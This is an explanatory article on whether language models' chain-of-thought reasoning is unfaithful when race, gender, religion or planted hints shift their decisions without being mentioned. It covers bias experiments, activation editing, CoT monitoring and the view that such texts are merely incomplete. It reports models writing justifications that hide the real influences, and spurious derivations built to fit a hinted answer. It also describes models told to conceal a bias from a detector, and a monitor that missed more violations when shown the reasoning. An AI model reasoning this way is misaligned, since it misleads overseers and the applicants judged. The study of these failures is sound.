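# Whether a bias that shows up across many answers but is never mentioned makes a language model's reasoning unfaithful

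## What the experiments measure and what "unfaithful" means

Language models can screen job applicants or assess loan applications, and can write out their reasoning before they decide. Experiments show that details such as an applicant's name, gender or religion shift these decisions on average, but the written reasoning rarely mentions them. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the reasoning unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

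### Chain of thought and its readers

A language model produces text in small pieces, and each piece depends on all the text before it. Its chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before or with its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. The model writes that it needs the third side, uses the Pythagorean theorem to get 13, and adds the sides to get 30. Steps like these often improve results because they split a hard problem into smaller ones.

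People can also use chains of thought to monitor AI systems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, argues that overseers can search a chain of thought for signs that a system intends to misbehave. It acknowledges that this method misses some misbehaviour and that developers could weaken it by changing how they build models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one AI agent to monitor another by reviewing both its actions and its reasoning text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) says that the company's researchers have so far relied on chains of thought for monitoring, and that they expect this to get harder as models grow more capable.

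A persuasive chain of thought can also mislead a monitor. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes a simulated security test in which one OpenAI model monitored another. The monitor missed 19 percent of the records that contained a violation, and 51 percent when it also received the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation does not explain the increase, and in other tests the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

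Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025 and estimated that 217 of them propose a method or a safety argument that assumes the chain of thought reflects the model's internal computation. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did so.

### One loan application in two versions

Experimenters can test whether a detail influences a model by changing only that detail and comparing the model's decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 2,500 synthetic loan applications, each of which stated an income, a credit score and similar facts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models tested, rejected one version of an application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Neither chain of thought cited religion. Both discussed the applicant's debt-to-income ratio,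 which was identical in the two versions. The model treated the ratio as an insurmountable concern when it rejected the application, and as a concern outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when it approved it.

The comparison is reliable only if the paired versions differ in the feature being tested and in nothing else that could affect the decision. A language model wrote the versions, and another model checked them for other such differences. This check removed 42 percent of the candidate features across the study's three tasks. Résumé length, for instance, failed because the longer résumés also listed more accomplishments.

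A discordant pair is a pair like the one above, in which two versions of one input received different decisions. The average effect is the difference between the two approval rates over all the pairs. For religion it was 3.7 percentage points in favour of applicants from minority religions. The two quantities have a simple relation. Let *a* be the number of pairs in which the model approved only the minority-religion version, and *b* the number in which it approved only the majority-religion version. Pairs with matching decisions add equally to both approval rates and cancel out, so over *n* pairs

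average effect = (*a* − *b*) / *n*.

With 2,500 pairs and an effect of 3.7 points, *a* exceeds *b* by about 92, but the total number of discordant pairs can be much larger. Arcuschin and colleagues give a range of 5 to 20 percent of pairs for their experiments. At 14 percent, for example, there would be 350 discordant pairs, with about 221 favouring the minority-religion version and 129 favouring the other. They use McNemar's test to compare *a* with *b*. If the religion sentence made no difference, flips in the two directions should be about equally common, and a gap as large as the observed one would occur by chance about once in a million tries.

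Some decisions change between versions by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves randomness in the output, and collected one response per version. Two runs on an identical application could disagree, so a single discordant pair may have nothing to do with religion.

The articulation rate, which many papers call the verbalization rate, is how often the reasoning cites a feature among the answers counted as influenced by it. Here the researchers looked only at discordant pairs, where the two decisions differ, because matching decisions give no sign of influence. The rate for religion was 12.4 percent, well under the 30 percent limit they had set. They call a feature an unverbalized bias when it has a significant average effect and an articulation rate below the limit. They use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, fair or unfair.

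Repeating the applicant's affiliation while summarising the file does not count as citing it, because the model has to use the feature as a ground for or against the decision. Dismissing religion as "not a factor" does count, so if religion tipped the decision, a text that dismissed it would raise the articulation rate while plainly misstating the reason. The rate therefore measures how often the model cites a feature, and a high rate does not prove candour. A language model sorted the texts and agreed with human annotators on 84 of 100 samples. Its errors leaned towards finding a citation where people found none, so missed citations are unlikely to explain the low figure for religion.

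### Injected cues and naturalistic features

*Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Turpin, 2023) describes one of the first experiments of this kind, which Turpin ran with Julian Michael, Ethan Perez and Sam Bowman. They gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions, with the options reordered so that the correct one was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions. When the researchers used such features to push models towards wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent, and the models' explanations supported the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. In later tests, which Barez and colleagues summarise, researchers at Anthropic wrote the supposed answer into the prompt as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25 percent of the cases in which it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 percent.

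These are injected cues, features that experimenters add to a prompt to push the model toward a particular answer. The experimenters know which answer the cue favors, so if a model abandons a correct answer for the one the hint names, the hint probably caused the change. Turpin likewise says that biasing features let researchers make a claim about the real reason for a prediction and set aside randomness in sampling. An option's position in a list also has no bearing on a question of fact, so nobody can defend it as a sensible reason that the model left out.

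An applicant's religion or the name on a résumé is a naturalistic feature, meaning one that belongs to the task as users would meet it. Testing such features makes an experiment more realistic but its results less certain. The biases that Arcuschin and colleagues detected had average effects between 1.5 and 6 percentage points, so most decisions would have come out the same either way, and those that changed did so in both directions. Some of the features may also be legitimate grounds for a decision. Spanish fluency raised one model's rate of interview offers for a job that did not require it, but an employer might still reasonably value the skill.

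### What faithfulness requires

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. The worst case for the judge may be an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful.

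Under this definition, a model's explanation can be unfaithful without any attempt to deceive, just as a person can sincerely give the wrong reason for choosing one job over another. Arcuschin and colleagues also hold that an unmentioned influence undermines oversight whether or not the omission is deliberate.

Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that every explanation approximates the process it describes and so loses information. They want researchers to report degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no verdict, if possible for single decisions as well as for whole models. An omission alone therefore can't make an explanation unfaithful, or every explanation would be. The judgment depends on how much the omitted factor mattered and what impression the text gives without it.

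They also observe that many tests of faithfulness assume that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. In the loan pair, the inputs are nearly identical but the decisions differ, so on this assumption the reasoning should differ too, as the two written texts do. Neither text mentions the one way in which the applications differed. That omission is suspicious, but the difference between the texts is not by itself evidence of unfaithfulness.

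Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard. They consider an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. It need not report every internal computation, but it fails if it omits an important factor. They still distinguish failures that are "actively misleading" from those where the text is "lossy, not false". *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines faithfulness by the route an influence takes. The chain of thought must carry the relevant information, it must help cause the answer, and no shortcut may run around it from the prompt to the answer. A sentence about religion that swayed the decision only by changing what the model wrote would meet the last two requirements, even if the model never mentioned it.

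Because these definitions differ so much, two researchers can agree on every result and still disagree about whether a model's reasoning is unfaithful. Different measures of faithfulness have also given divergent results on the same data, according to earlier work cited in *Lie to Me* (2026). Some researchers prefer to study monitorability, roughly the extent to which an overseer can detect what a model is doing, and *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) presents it as a concrete alternative to faithfulness. Omissions still matter under this approach, because a monitor can miss an influence that the model never mentions, even when every sentence in the model's reasoning is true.

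### From a shifted average to a misstated reason

The claim that religion shifts the model's decisions in the loan test is easy to confuse with the claim that a particular explanation misstates why the model rejected a particular application. The average effect is direct evidence for the first claim, provided that the paired versions differ only in religion. The second claim requires three more premises.

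The reasoning about a particular application is unfaithful only if the religion sentence affected the decision. An average over 2,500 pairs does not identify the applications where it did, because the few hundred flips include some that went against the trend and some that were due to chance.

To be unfaithful, the explanation must also deny or hide the influence. An explanation that attributes the decision to financial grounds alone denies it. One that calls the debt-to-income ratio insurmountable comes close to hiding it, because the same model accepted that ratio in the other version. An explanation that weighs several considerations is harder to fault, since each may have affected the decision as described.

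Finally, calling the text unfaithful assumes that someone is offering it as an account of what caused the answer. A loan officer's memo makes the case for a decision, and few readers take it for a report on the officer's psychology. The prompts in these experiments are ambiguous on this point. For the university admissions task, Arcuschin and colleagues told the model to "think through your reasoning step by step, considering all relevant factors". They did not tell it to report what influenced its assessment. They treat the chain of thought as an output to monitor, not as ground truth about internal computation. But people who use the text to audit a model do read it as an account of causes, so the assumption holds for them.

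There are three views on whether leaving a bias unmentioned makes the reasoning unfaithful. Arcuschin and colleagues argue that it does, because the text doesn't reflect how the model reaches its conclusions. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint, which supports the second view, that such explanations are incomplete rather than false. The third view is that the text is real reasoning, but the biasing feature influenced it. This draws on Turpin's distinction between the explanation a model writes and the reason it produced that explanation.

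## The view that the omission makes the reasoning unfaithful

Researchers who hold this view treat an explanation as a basis for predicting other decisions. A loan officer who writes that a high debt-to-income ratio rules out an application implies that the ratio would rule it out for any applicant. If the officer then approves an otherwise identical application from someone of another faith, the explanation has misled everyone who relied on it, even if the officer didn't intend to mislead them.

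Turpin describes the most general test of faithfulness as having people read an explanation, work out what it implies about the model's behaviour on new inputs, and compare that with what the model does. This takes a great deal of manual reading. The 2023 experiments avoided it by using features that models were unlikely to mention, such as the correct option always being (A). The researchers then only had to compare the models' answers with and without the feature. If the answers moved towards the option the feature favoured, the explanations had left out something that the answers depended on.

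Inferring unfaithfulness from the omission requires a systematic influence, because a model's answer can also change through random sampling or trivial rewording. The biasing features in Turpin et al. shifted answers in a predictable direction, and the models' explanations attributed those answers to other causes.

The explanations also changed to fit the biased answers, for instance by relying on ambiguities in the question. In many cases a model reasoned normally until near the end, then added a caveat or made a mistake that led to the biased answer. Without worked examples in the prompt, writing out the reasoning could make models more susceptible to a bias than answering directly. Barez and colleagues describe a similar case from the later experiments with hints. A trigonometry problem came with the hint "the answer is 4", and the model produced a multi-step derivation that reached 4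 through spurious arithmetic. That derivation gives readers a false account of where the 4 came from, which is worse than only leaving out the hint.

In *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Turpin calls the test "necessary, but not sufficient". A model that fails has given an unfaithful explanation, but a model that passes may still misreport its reasons in ways the test does not cover. Turpin also gives reasons to expect failures. Training does not reward models for accurately reporting why they gave an answer, and training on human ratings may favour explanations that merely look good. Models also learn from human explanations, which often leave out causes because people write them to persuade.

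Later work has made the idea more precise and extended it beyond planted cues. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton (2025) defines faithfulness by comparing the concepts an explanation implies were influential with those that actually were. An explanation is less faithful if it leaves out an influential concept or cites one that had no influence. To find the actual influences, Matton used a second language model to alter one concept at a time and estimated how the answers changed. On a task about social bias, some explanations hid the bias's influence. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' own values can also shift their answers without disclosure, and found this in every model tested.

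*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes an automated method that finds many more such cases without planted hints. It also notes that a chain of thought is traditionally classed as unfaithful when it gives a wrong cause, but not when it omits an important part of the decision, even though the omission leaves a reader unable to predict the model's action. People who call unmentioned biases unfaithful therefore have to show either that the omission amounts to a false account or that the traditional category is too narrow. Their main evidence comes from experiments on hiring and lending.

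### Résumés with only the name changed

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to decide which job candidates to interview. They used 111 real résumés from IT workers and changed only the name and pronouns, to signal that the candidate was a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement about equal treatment.

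Earlier studies had found that such instructions work, and Karvonen and Marks found the same in a simple setting. But the gaps between groups returned when the researchers added details that a real employer might include. With Meta's name, locations and culture description in the prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning before the decision removed the measurable gap, but it came back when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Across all the models and settings, the differences in interview rates reached 12 percentage points and consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Meta's description contained language about diversity, but the gaps stayed about as large after the researchers deleted it.

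They then read the reasoning of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the conditions where the gaps were statistically significant. They searched for keywords and had GPT-4o review the texts. Neither method found any justification that mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet because it was trained to reason before it answers, and some earlier work suggested that such models are more candid. In the setting they examined, it offered interviews to Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. They focused on the 63 résumés for which its decision changed between versions, and again found no acknowledgement of race or gender.

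One of these résumés described a network specialist with a military background and an engineering degree. The model accepted the candidate when the name was Tamika Williams and rejected the candidate when it was Todd Baker. Both times, it listed the military background and the résumé's format as concerns. It wrote that Williams's "core IT skills are transferable" and that her 20 years of experience made her worth interviewing, but that the same background "might not put him in the top tier" when the candidate was Baker. The names differ in both race and gender, so it is impossible to tell from this pair which mattered, and the model might also have decided differently on a second run with the same résumé.

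The prompts may partly explain why the reasoning never mentioned race or gender. All of them warned against bias, and each of the four instructions named both race and gender. Such a warning may make a model less likely to write about either, so a neutral prompt might have produced some mentions. The standard format also asked for only one or two sentences of reasoning, which left little room for minor factors, but that cannot explain the lack of mentions from Claude 4 Sonnet, whose published examples run to many lines. The warnings also strengthen one part of the case for unfaithfulness, because an employer who had told the model to ignore race, and then read reasoning that discussed only skills and experience, would naturally conclude that the model had complied.

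### Removing race and gender from the activations

A gap in interview rates shows that changing the name changed some decisions, but it does not show what information in the name affected them. Karvonen and Marks studied this by editing the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text.

They first ran each model on short synthetic scenarios in which the people differed by race or gender. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other, after which some rescaling gave a direction in the space of activations that tracks race, and another that tracks gender. When the model later read a résumé, they moved its activations to a neutral point along both directions. For a single direction, the edit is

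v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u,

where v is the original activation, u is the direction scaled to length one, ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v extends along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit leaves every other component of the activation alone. They applied it at every layer and every position in the text.

This usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the résumé had no name and indicated race only through membership of a college alumni network, such as Howard University's, a historically Black university, or nearby Georgetown's. The researchers had not used colleges to find the direction, so the result suggests that the models inferred race from the affiliation and that this affected their decisions.

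They could make these edits only on models with publicly accessible internals: Gemma-2 27B, two sizes of Gemma-3, and Mistral Small 24B. They reported their analysis of the written reasoning for commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose activations they could not change. The study therefore did not show both internal evidence and reasoning that omits the bias in any one model. Connecting the two requires an analogy, which is reasonable because the gaps ran in the same direction everywhere.

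The edit was also less precise in Gemma-3 12B, where it raised the overall acceptance rate in the realistic setting from 53.5 to 67 percent, or 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But closing a 12-point racial gap entirely by accepting more White candidates would add about 6 points to the average, and closing an equally large gender gap would add 6 more, for a total of about 12. The edit probably changed something else in this model's judgment too. The model's score on a standard test of knowledge also fell by 3.7 points. The other three models changed less on both measures.

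### A search for unlisted biases

Karvonen and Marks set out to look for race and gender bias. Arcuschin and colleagues, whose loan experiment appears above, wanted a method that could find biases nobody had thought to list. They presented it at ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

Stated formally, their definition of an unverbalized bias has a causal condition and a condition on the text. Let D⁺ and D⁻ be the discordant pairs that flipped in favour of the feature and against it. The causal condition is that the two differ in size by more than chance would explain. For the other condition, let V equal 1 if the reasoning for either version cites the feature as a ground for the decision, and 0 if neither does. The average of V over all the discordant pairs must not exceed a threshold τ:

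(1 / |D⁺ ∪ D⁻|) × ΣV ≤ τ, with τ = 0.3.

The search for such features starts by sorting a task's inputs into ten groups of similar cases and taking three from each. OpenAI's o3 model is given these 30 inputs, but not the answers of the model being tested, and proposes features that might sway a biased decision-maker. GPT-4.1-mini then writes two versions of each input for each feature, and GPT-5.2 checks a sample of up to 100 pairs. A feature stays in the study only if at least three-quarters of its pairs isolate it cleanly or nearly so.

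The tested model first makes a decision for each original input. If it cites a feature in more than 30 percent of these answers, the researchers drop that feature because the model already discusses it. They test the remaining features in stages, starting with 20 inputs from each group and doubling the number each time. At every stage, they check how often the reasoning cites the feature in pairs where the decision flips, and they use McNemar's test to compare the number of flips in each direction.

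Testing many features can produce false alarms. At the usual 5 percent significance level, testing 100 features that have no effect would still flag about five. The researchers therefore divide the 5 percent by the number of features, so with 100 features, each must meet a 0.05 percent level. Checking the data repeatedly creates a similar risk, which they control with a rule from clinical trials that requires very strong evidence early on and less later. They also drop a feature when its chance of reaching significance falls below 1 percent.

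In the loan task, the search started with 152 features for Claude Sonnet 4 and kept three. It excluded 68 because the model cited them too often in its original answers, another 59 because the model cited them too often in discordant pairs, and 22 because they did not reach significance. The search therefore selected the reported biases partly because the model rarely mentioned them, which matters for any comparison of their articulation rates with those from other experiments.

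### What the search found

The team tested seven models on hiring, lending and university admissions and found 52 unverbalized biases, with an average effect of 3.4 percentage points. An effect of that size means that about 34 more applications in every thousand succeed with the favoured version than with the other. The table gives one example of each main kind of bias.

| Model and task | Favoured version | Average effect (points) | Cited in flips |
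|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority religion | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | Female applicant | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B, loans | Formal tone | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, loans | Flawless English | 3.5 | 1.0% |
| QwQ-32B, hiring | Fluent Spanish | 4.0 | 11.8% |

Six of the models showed, between them, 22 gender biases, all favouring women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all favouring minority groups. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination in the other direction, but they have no direct evidence for this.

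The ethnicity example shows why they regard the omission as more than a missing detail. A 55-year-old janitor with a stated income of $156,564 applied for a loan to buy a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 noted that the income was implausibly high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same figure "a strong income level" and approved the loan. The rejection would seem sensible to someone who read only that response. But it implies that the mismatch between income and job decided the outcome, and the approved application had the same mismatch.

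The case for calling the reasoning unfaithful combines two kinds of evidence. The average over many pairs shows that ethnicity affects the model's decisions, which a single pair can't show because its decisions may differ by chance. The individual texts show the model using the same facts to justify opposite decisions.

The omission is also avoidable, since Grok 4.1 Fast, made by xAI, often inferred an applicant's race from the name and wrote the inference down. For one race-related feature in the admissions task, it did so in 67.5 percent of its answers to the original applications, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. In admissions it sometimes counted minority status in the applicant's favour, writing that it "adds diversity value". In lending it tended to note an applicant's background and then call it irrelevant. Of 30 features that the search flagged in at least one of the other models,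 only three were also flagged in Grok. Grok mentioned ten of the others too often for them to count as unmentioned biases, and the remaining 17 had no significant effect on it.

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that the same racial bias operates in Grok and GPT-4.1, and that only Grok mentions it. Their data do not quite establish this, because Grok cited race so often that they dropped it before measuring whether it changed Grok's decisions. The comparison does show that a model can mention race while reasoning about an application. Their results for English proficiency also suggest that models can mention features of this kind. Models seldom cited English proficiency in lending, but when the researchers tested it in hiring, it had an effect of 21.5 points and models cited it in their reasoning in 79 percent of cases.

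### Checks on the method

The researchers planted biases in Gemma 3 27B to test whether the search could find them. They instructed the model to favour one version of a feature, using 20 features and both directions. In half of the 80 set-ups, they told the model to state the preference openly. In the other half, they told it to keep the preference out of its reasoning, to justify each decision on financial grounds, and to expect a detection system to read the result.

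The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases, or 85 percent, and got the direction right every time. It also correctly excluded all 40 open ones. It missed six secret biases because the model that checks for citations misclassified ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the feature. In a related experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo was given a political identity and told to hide it. Answering as a Republican raised its rate of agreement with political statements by 23 points, and its reasoning never mentioned the identity.

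These experiments show that a written justification can look complete while something else drives the decision. They are weaker evidence about biases that occur without instructions. The planted instructions were to always approve or reject based on the feature, which should produce a far larger effect than 3 or 4 points. Every set-up also contained a planted bias, so the experiments cannot measure how often the search reports a bias where none exists.

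The two authors labelled 100 texts to check the citation detector. They agreed well but not perfectly, which suggests that it is sometimes hard to tell whether a text mentions a feature or relies on it. The detector made 8 errors on the 79 texts that people found clear and 7 on the 21 that they found doubtful.

### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

Some pairs that differ in more than the intended feature probably passed the automated quality check. One author rated 75 pairs by hand, and the check came within one point of those ratings on a five-point scale in 80 percent of cases. Such flaws are unlikely to explain all of the gender and race effects, because those effects run in a consistent direction across tasks and companies, but they could explain an individual result.

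The detector can also miss an indirect admission. If a model cites an activity strongly associated with one ethnic group, the detector records no mention of ethnicity, even though an informed reader might recognise the connection. To that extent, the low articulation rates understate how much the reasoning reveals.

Arcuschin and colleagues leave users of the method to judge whether a flagged feature is a legitimate consideration, but they investigated the preference for Spanish further. They added fluency in Spanish, French, German or Mandarin to résumés and tested four models on 200 pairs for each language. Spanish raised the rate of interview offers by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German had effects close to zero. Mandarin had a clear effect on only one model. This suggests that the models responded partly to the ethnic associations of Spanish and not just to the skill. However, none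 of the results remained significant after the full statistical corrections, and the test did not include QwQ-32B, the model in which the search had found the preference.

The exact size of many of the effects is also uncertain. Of the 52 flagged biases, 17 have 95 percent confidence intervals that include zero. These intervals come from the Agresti-Caffo method, which treats the two acceptance rates as if they belonged to separate groups of applicants. The claim that all 52 are significant is based on McNemar's test, which is more sensitive to small differences because it uses the fact that each application appears in both versions. The wide intervals therefore do not overturn the test results.

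Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because their strict criteria suppress borderline findings. Strict criteria cause the search to miss some biases, but they don't make the reported effects too small. They may do the opposite, since an effect that chance has enlarged is more likely to pass. In one of their own checks, the team rewrote the résumé pairs for nine features three times and ran Gemma 3 12B on each set. Every feature's effect kept the same direction throughout, but the four features that the search had previously flagged had an average effect of about 1.6 points, compared with 2.0 for the five it had not flagged. Whether a feature was flagged is therefore a poor guide to how strongly it affects a particular model.

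Arcuschin and colleagues do not claim that the models conceal their biases deliberately, and their argument does not depend on it. A reviewer who read only Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning on the loan applications would learn about credit scores and debt ratios. After reading the rejected janitor's file, a careful reviewer would verify his income but would have no reason to ask about race. The reviewer would need to compare paired applications to discover the pattern, whether the model had hidden the influence or had failed to report it.

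## The view that the explanation is incomplete rather than false

Some researchers accept that a language model's chain of thought often omits things that affected the answer, but they deny that an omission makes the rest of the text false. Similarly, a loan officer who rejects an application because of the applicant's debts may also have been influenced by a spelling mistake or by the previous file. A memo that mentions only the debts would then be incomplete, but everything in it would be true if the debts did count against the applicant.

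The argument for this view starts from how models compute. A model processes its input through many components at once, while a text presents one step after another, so any readable account has to select and compress. Barez and colleagues accept this premise but draw the opposite conclusion. In their example, a model that divides 24 by 3 may recall the result as a fact, recognise it from the multiplication table for 8 and calculate it, in parallel. A single narrative can describe at most one of these routes, so no explanation could meet a standard that required it to mention every influence.

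On this view, readers should ask whether the factors the text names affected the answer. A rejection that cites an applicant's debt-to-income ratio passes this test if the ratio counted against the applicant, even if the applicant's religion did too.

### The comparison with human explanations

The blogger nostalgebraist makes this argument informally in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. A difficult decision can depend on a huge number of factors. People are unaware of some of them, and listing the rest could take an enormous number of words. Nobody expects a person to provide such a list, so nostalgebraist sees no reason to expect one from a model.

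The essay also questions what the experiments measure. Researchers would like to know whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer, but nobody understands the inside of these models well enough to check. Instead, many experiments test whether the answer depends on anything besides the text. A model passes if its behaviour fits a simple chain:

question → chain of thought → answer.

According to nostalgebraist, an answer's dependence on the written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for that reasoning to be a true account. It isn't necessary because a model may work out the answer to an easy question before it writes anything. The text and the answer then both reflect the same earlier reasoning, so the text can be accurate even though changing it would not change the answer. Dependence isn't sufficient because the answer may depend on the text in a way that readers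 can't see. For example, the text could argue for an answer on one ground while its choice of words encoded another. The answer would then depend only on the text, but the stated reason would be false.

Easy questions are a particular problem for experiments that corrupt a model's reasoning and check whether the answer follows. In the essay's example, a machine forces a person to say that everyone in France speaks Italian, but the person regains control just before naming the main language of Paris. "French" is the honest answer, but it would count as unfaithful in the experiment because it contradicts the preceding words. Larger models have scored as less faithful on such tests, perhaps only because more of the questions are easy for them.

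nostalgebraist later added a note to correct the essay's account of the 2023 experiments by Turpin and colleagues. The essay had said that the chain of thought stayed roughly the same while the biasing feature changed the answer. In fact, the explanations changed to fit the biased answers. nostalgebraist thinks the essay's main conclusions survive. But the correction does weaken the comparison with a short memo, because a model that produces new arguments for a biased answer has done more than leave something out. It also raises the possibility that the feature influenced the answer through the text, in which case the text was part of how the model reached it.

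Barez and colleagues give three reasons for holding models to a higher standard than people. First, in critical fields, others can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, but developers often use chains of thought without any such check. Second, a model can learn in training to hide an objective, while people do not normally learn to separate their real thoughts from what they say. Third, researchers are free to inspect a model's activations, but it would be illegal and immoral to inspect a person's thoughts at will. These are good reasons to demand more complete explanations from models, but they do not show that an incomplete explanation is false.

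### Three kinds of hint

The most detailed experimental case for this view is *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, which Zaman and Srivastava presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2026. They used multiple-choice questions from ARC-Easy and OpenbookQA, which cover basic science, and from StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions such as whether a coin can travel along a sea of mercury. They ran all their tests on three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3 8B). The latest version of the paper adds two larger models, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, for most of the tests, on two of the three question collections.

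For each question, the researchers randomly picked an option that the model had not chosen and hinted that it was correct. They did this in three ways:

- The professor hint stated that a Stanford professor thought this was the answer.
- The metadata hint gave the answer in XML, a format for machine-readable labels.
- The black-squares hint marked the correct options in some worked examples with black squares, and put the same mark on the suggested option in the new question.

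Zaman and Srivastava then took the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer and had a judge model, gpt-oss-20b, check whether the reasoning credited the hint. If it did not, the usual test labels the explanation unfaithful. For the three small models, this test labelled about 80 percent or more of the explanations unfaithful in every setting, and nearly all of them with the metadata and black-squares hints. They do not dispute these results, which match earlier findings, but they disagree with labelling the explanations unfaithful.

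The judge was often wrong about individual texts. It agreed with human annotators on 80 of 100, but its reported precision and recall imply that it found only 5 of the 16 acknowledgements the annotators found, and marked 9 others that they did not. These errors nearly cancel in the total, since the judge counted 86 texts without an acknowledgement and the annotators counted 84. The overall rate is therefore more reliable than the individual labels.

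### Whether the text affected the answer

Zaman and Srivastava applied two other tests to the explanations that did not mention the hint. One, the filler-token test, replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and has the model answer again. If the answer changes, the test counts the chain of thought as faithful, because the answer depended on it.

In the unlearning test, researchers train the model further to make it less likely to produce one step of its reasoning, then ask the question again without a chain of thought. If the answer changes after they do this for at least one step, they count the whole explanation as faithful. They can use the test only where the model originally gave the same answer with and without reasoning.

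The table combines the results for the professor hint across the question collections.

| Model | Switched to the hinted answer | Did not credit the hint | Passed filler-token test | Passed unlearning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 287 | 280 (98%) | 89 of 280 (32%) | 133 of 173 (77%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,821 | 1,497 (82%) | 565 of 1,497 (38%) | 264 of 985 (27%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 676 | 643 (95%) | 53 of 118 (45%) | 49 of 58 (84%) |
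| Qwen 3 32B | 227 | 165 (73%) | 44 of 165 (27%) | Not run |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 266 | 193 (73%) | 17 of 193 (9%) | Not run |

Many explanations that fail one test of faithfulness therefore pass another. But the results for the largest model give little support to the incompleteness view. Only 9 percent of its explanations passed the filler-token test with the professor hint, and only 1 of 659 passed with the metadata hint. In nearly all those cases, the model gave the hinted answer with or without its written reasoning.

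The high pass rates for Llama 3 8B are based on few cases. After a hint, the model often wrote nothing or only repeated the end-of-text marker, so only 118 of its 643 explanations were left for the filler-token test. An empty text isn't an incomplete explanation, because it names no factors that could be true.

The unlearning results also depend on how strongly the researchers edit the model. In trial runs with Gemma on ARC-Easy, 3 percent of explanations passed at the weakest setting and 100 percent at the strongest. Zaman and Srivastava chose the setting that best removed the targeted step while leaving at least 95 percent of the model's answers to other questions unchanged. This rule is sensible, but a different one would have produced very different percentages. The test is also lenient, since an explanation passes if even one of its steps is relevant.

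The filler-token test is also hard to interpret because the hint stays in the prompt, so a model can still follow it after dots replace its reasoning. And most of the published examples end by stating the answer, which the dots remove along with the reasons. An explanation could therefore pass the test because the model had been repeating its own stated conclusion.

Neither test checks whether the text left out something important. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* treats this as a separate requirement. If P is the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer, the text is complete when

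I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.

This requirement means that the prompt adds almost no information about the answer for someone who already has the text. A text can affect the answer and still fail to meet it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measures a different kind of omission by comparing how much each step depends on earlier steps with how much dependence its content logically requires. The measure takes the prompt as given, so it would not detect the influence of a hint or an applicant's religion.

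### More attempts at an explanation

If models omit hints because a short text has no room for everything, then more room should lead to more mentions. Zaman and Srivastava decided against asking for longer texts, because models may stop early anyway and forcing them to continue could make their output unnatural. They ran each model 128 times on every question instead, and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* explanations would credit the hint. They call this faithful@k. If *n* runs switched to the hinted answer and *c* of those credited the hint, then for that question

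faithful@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the probability that none of the *k* chosen explanations credits the hint. Suppose that 10 runs switched and one of them credited the hint. With *k* = 1, the result is 0.1. With *k* = 5, it is 1 − 126/252, or 0.5.

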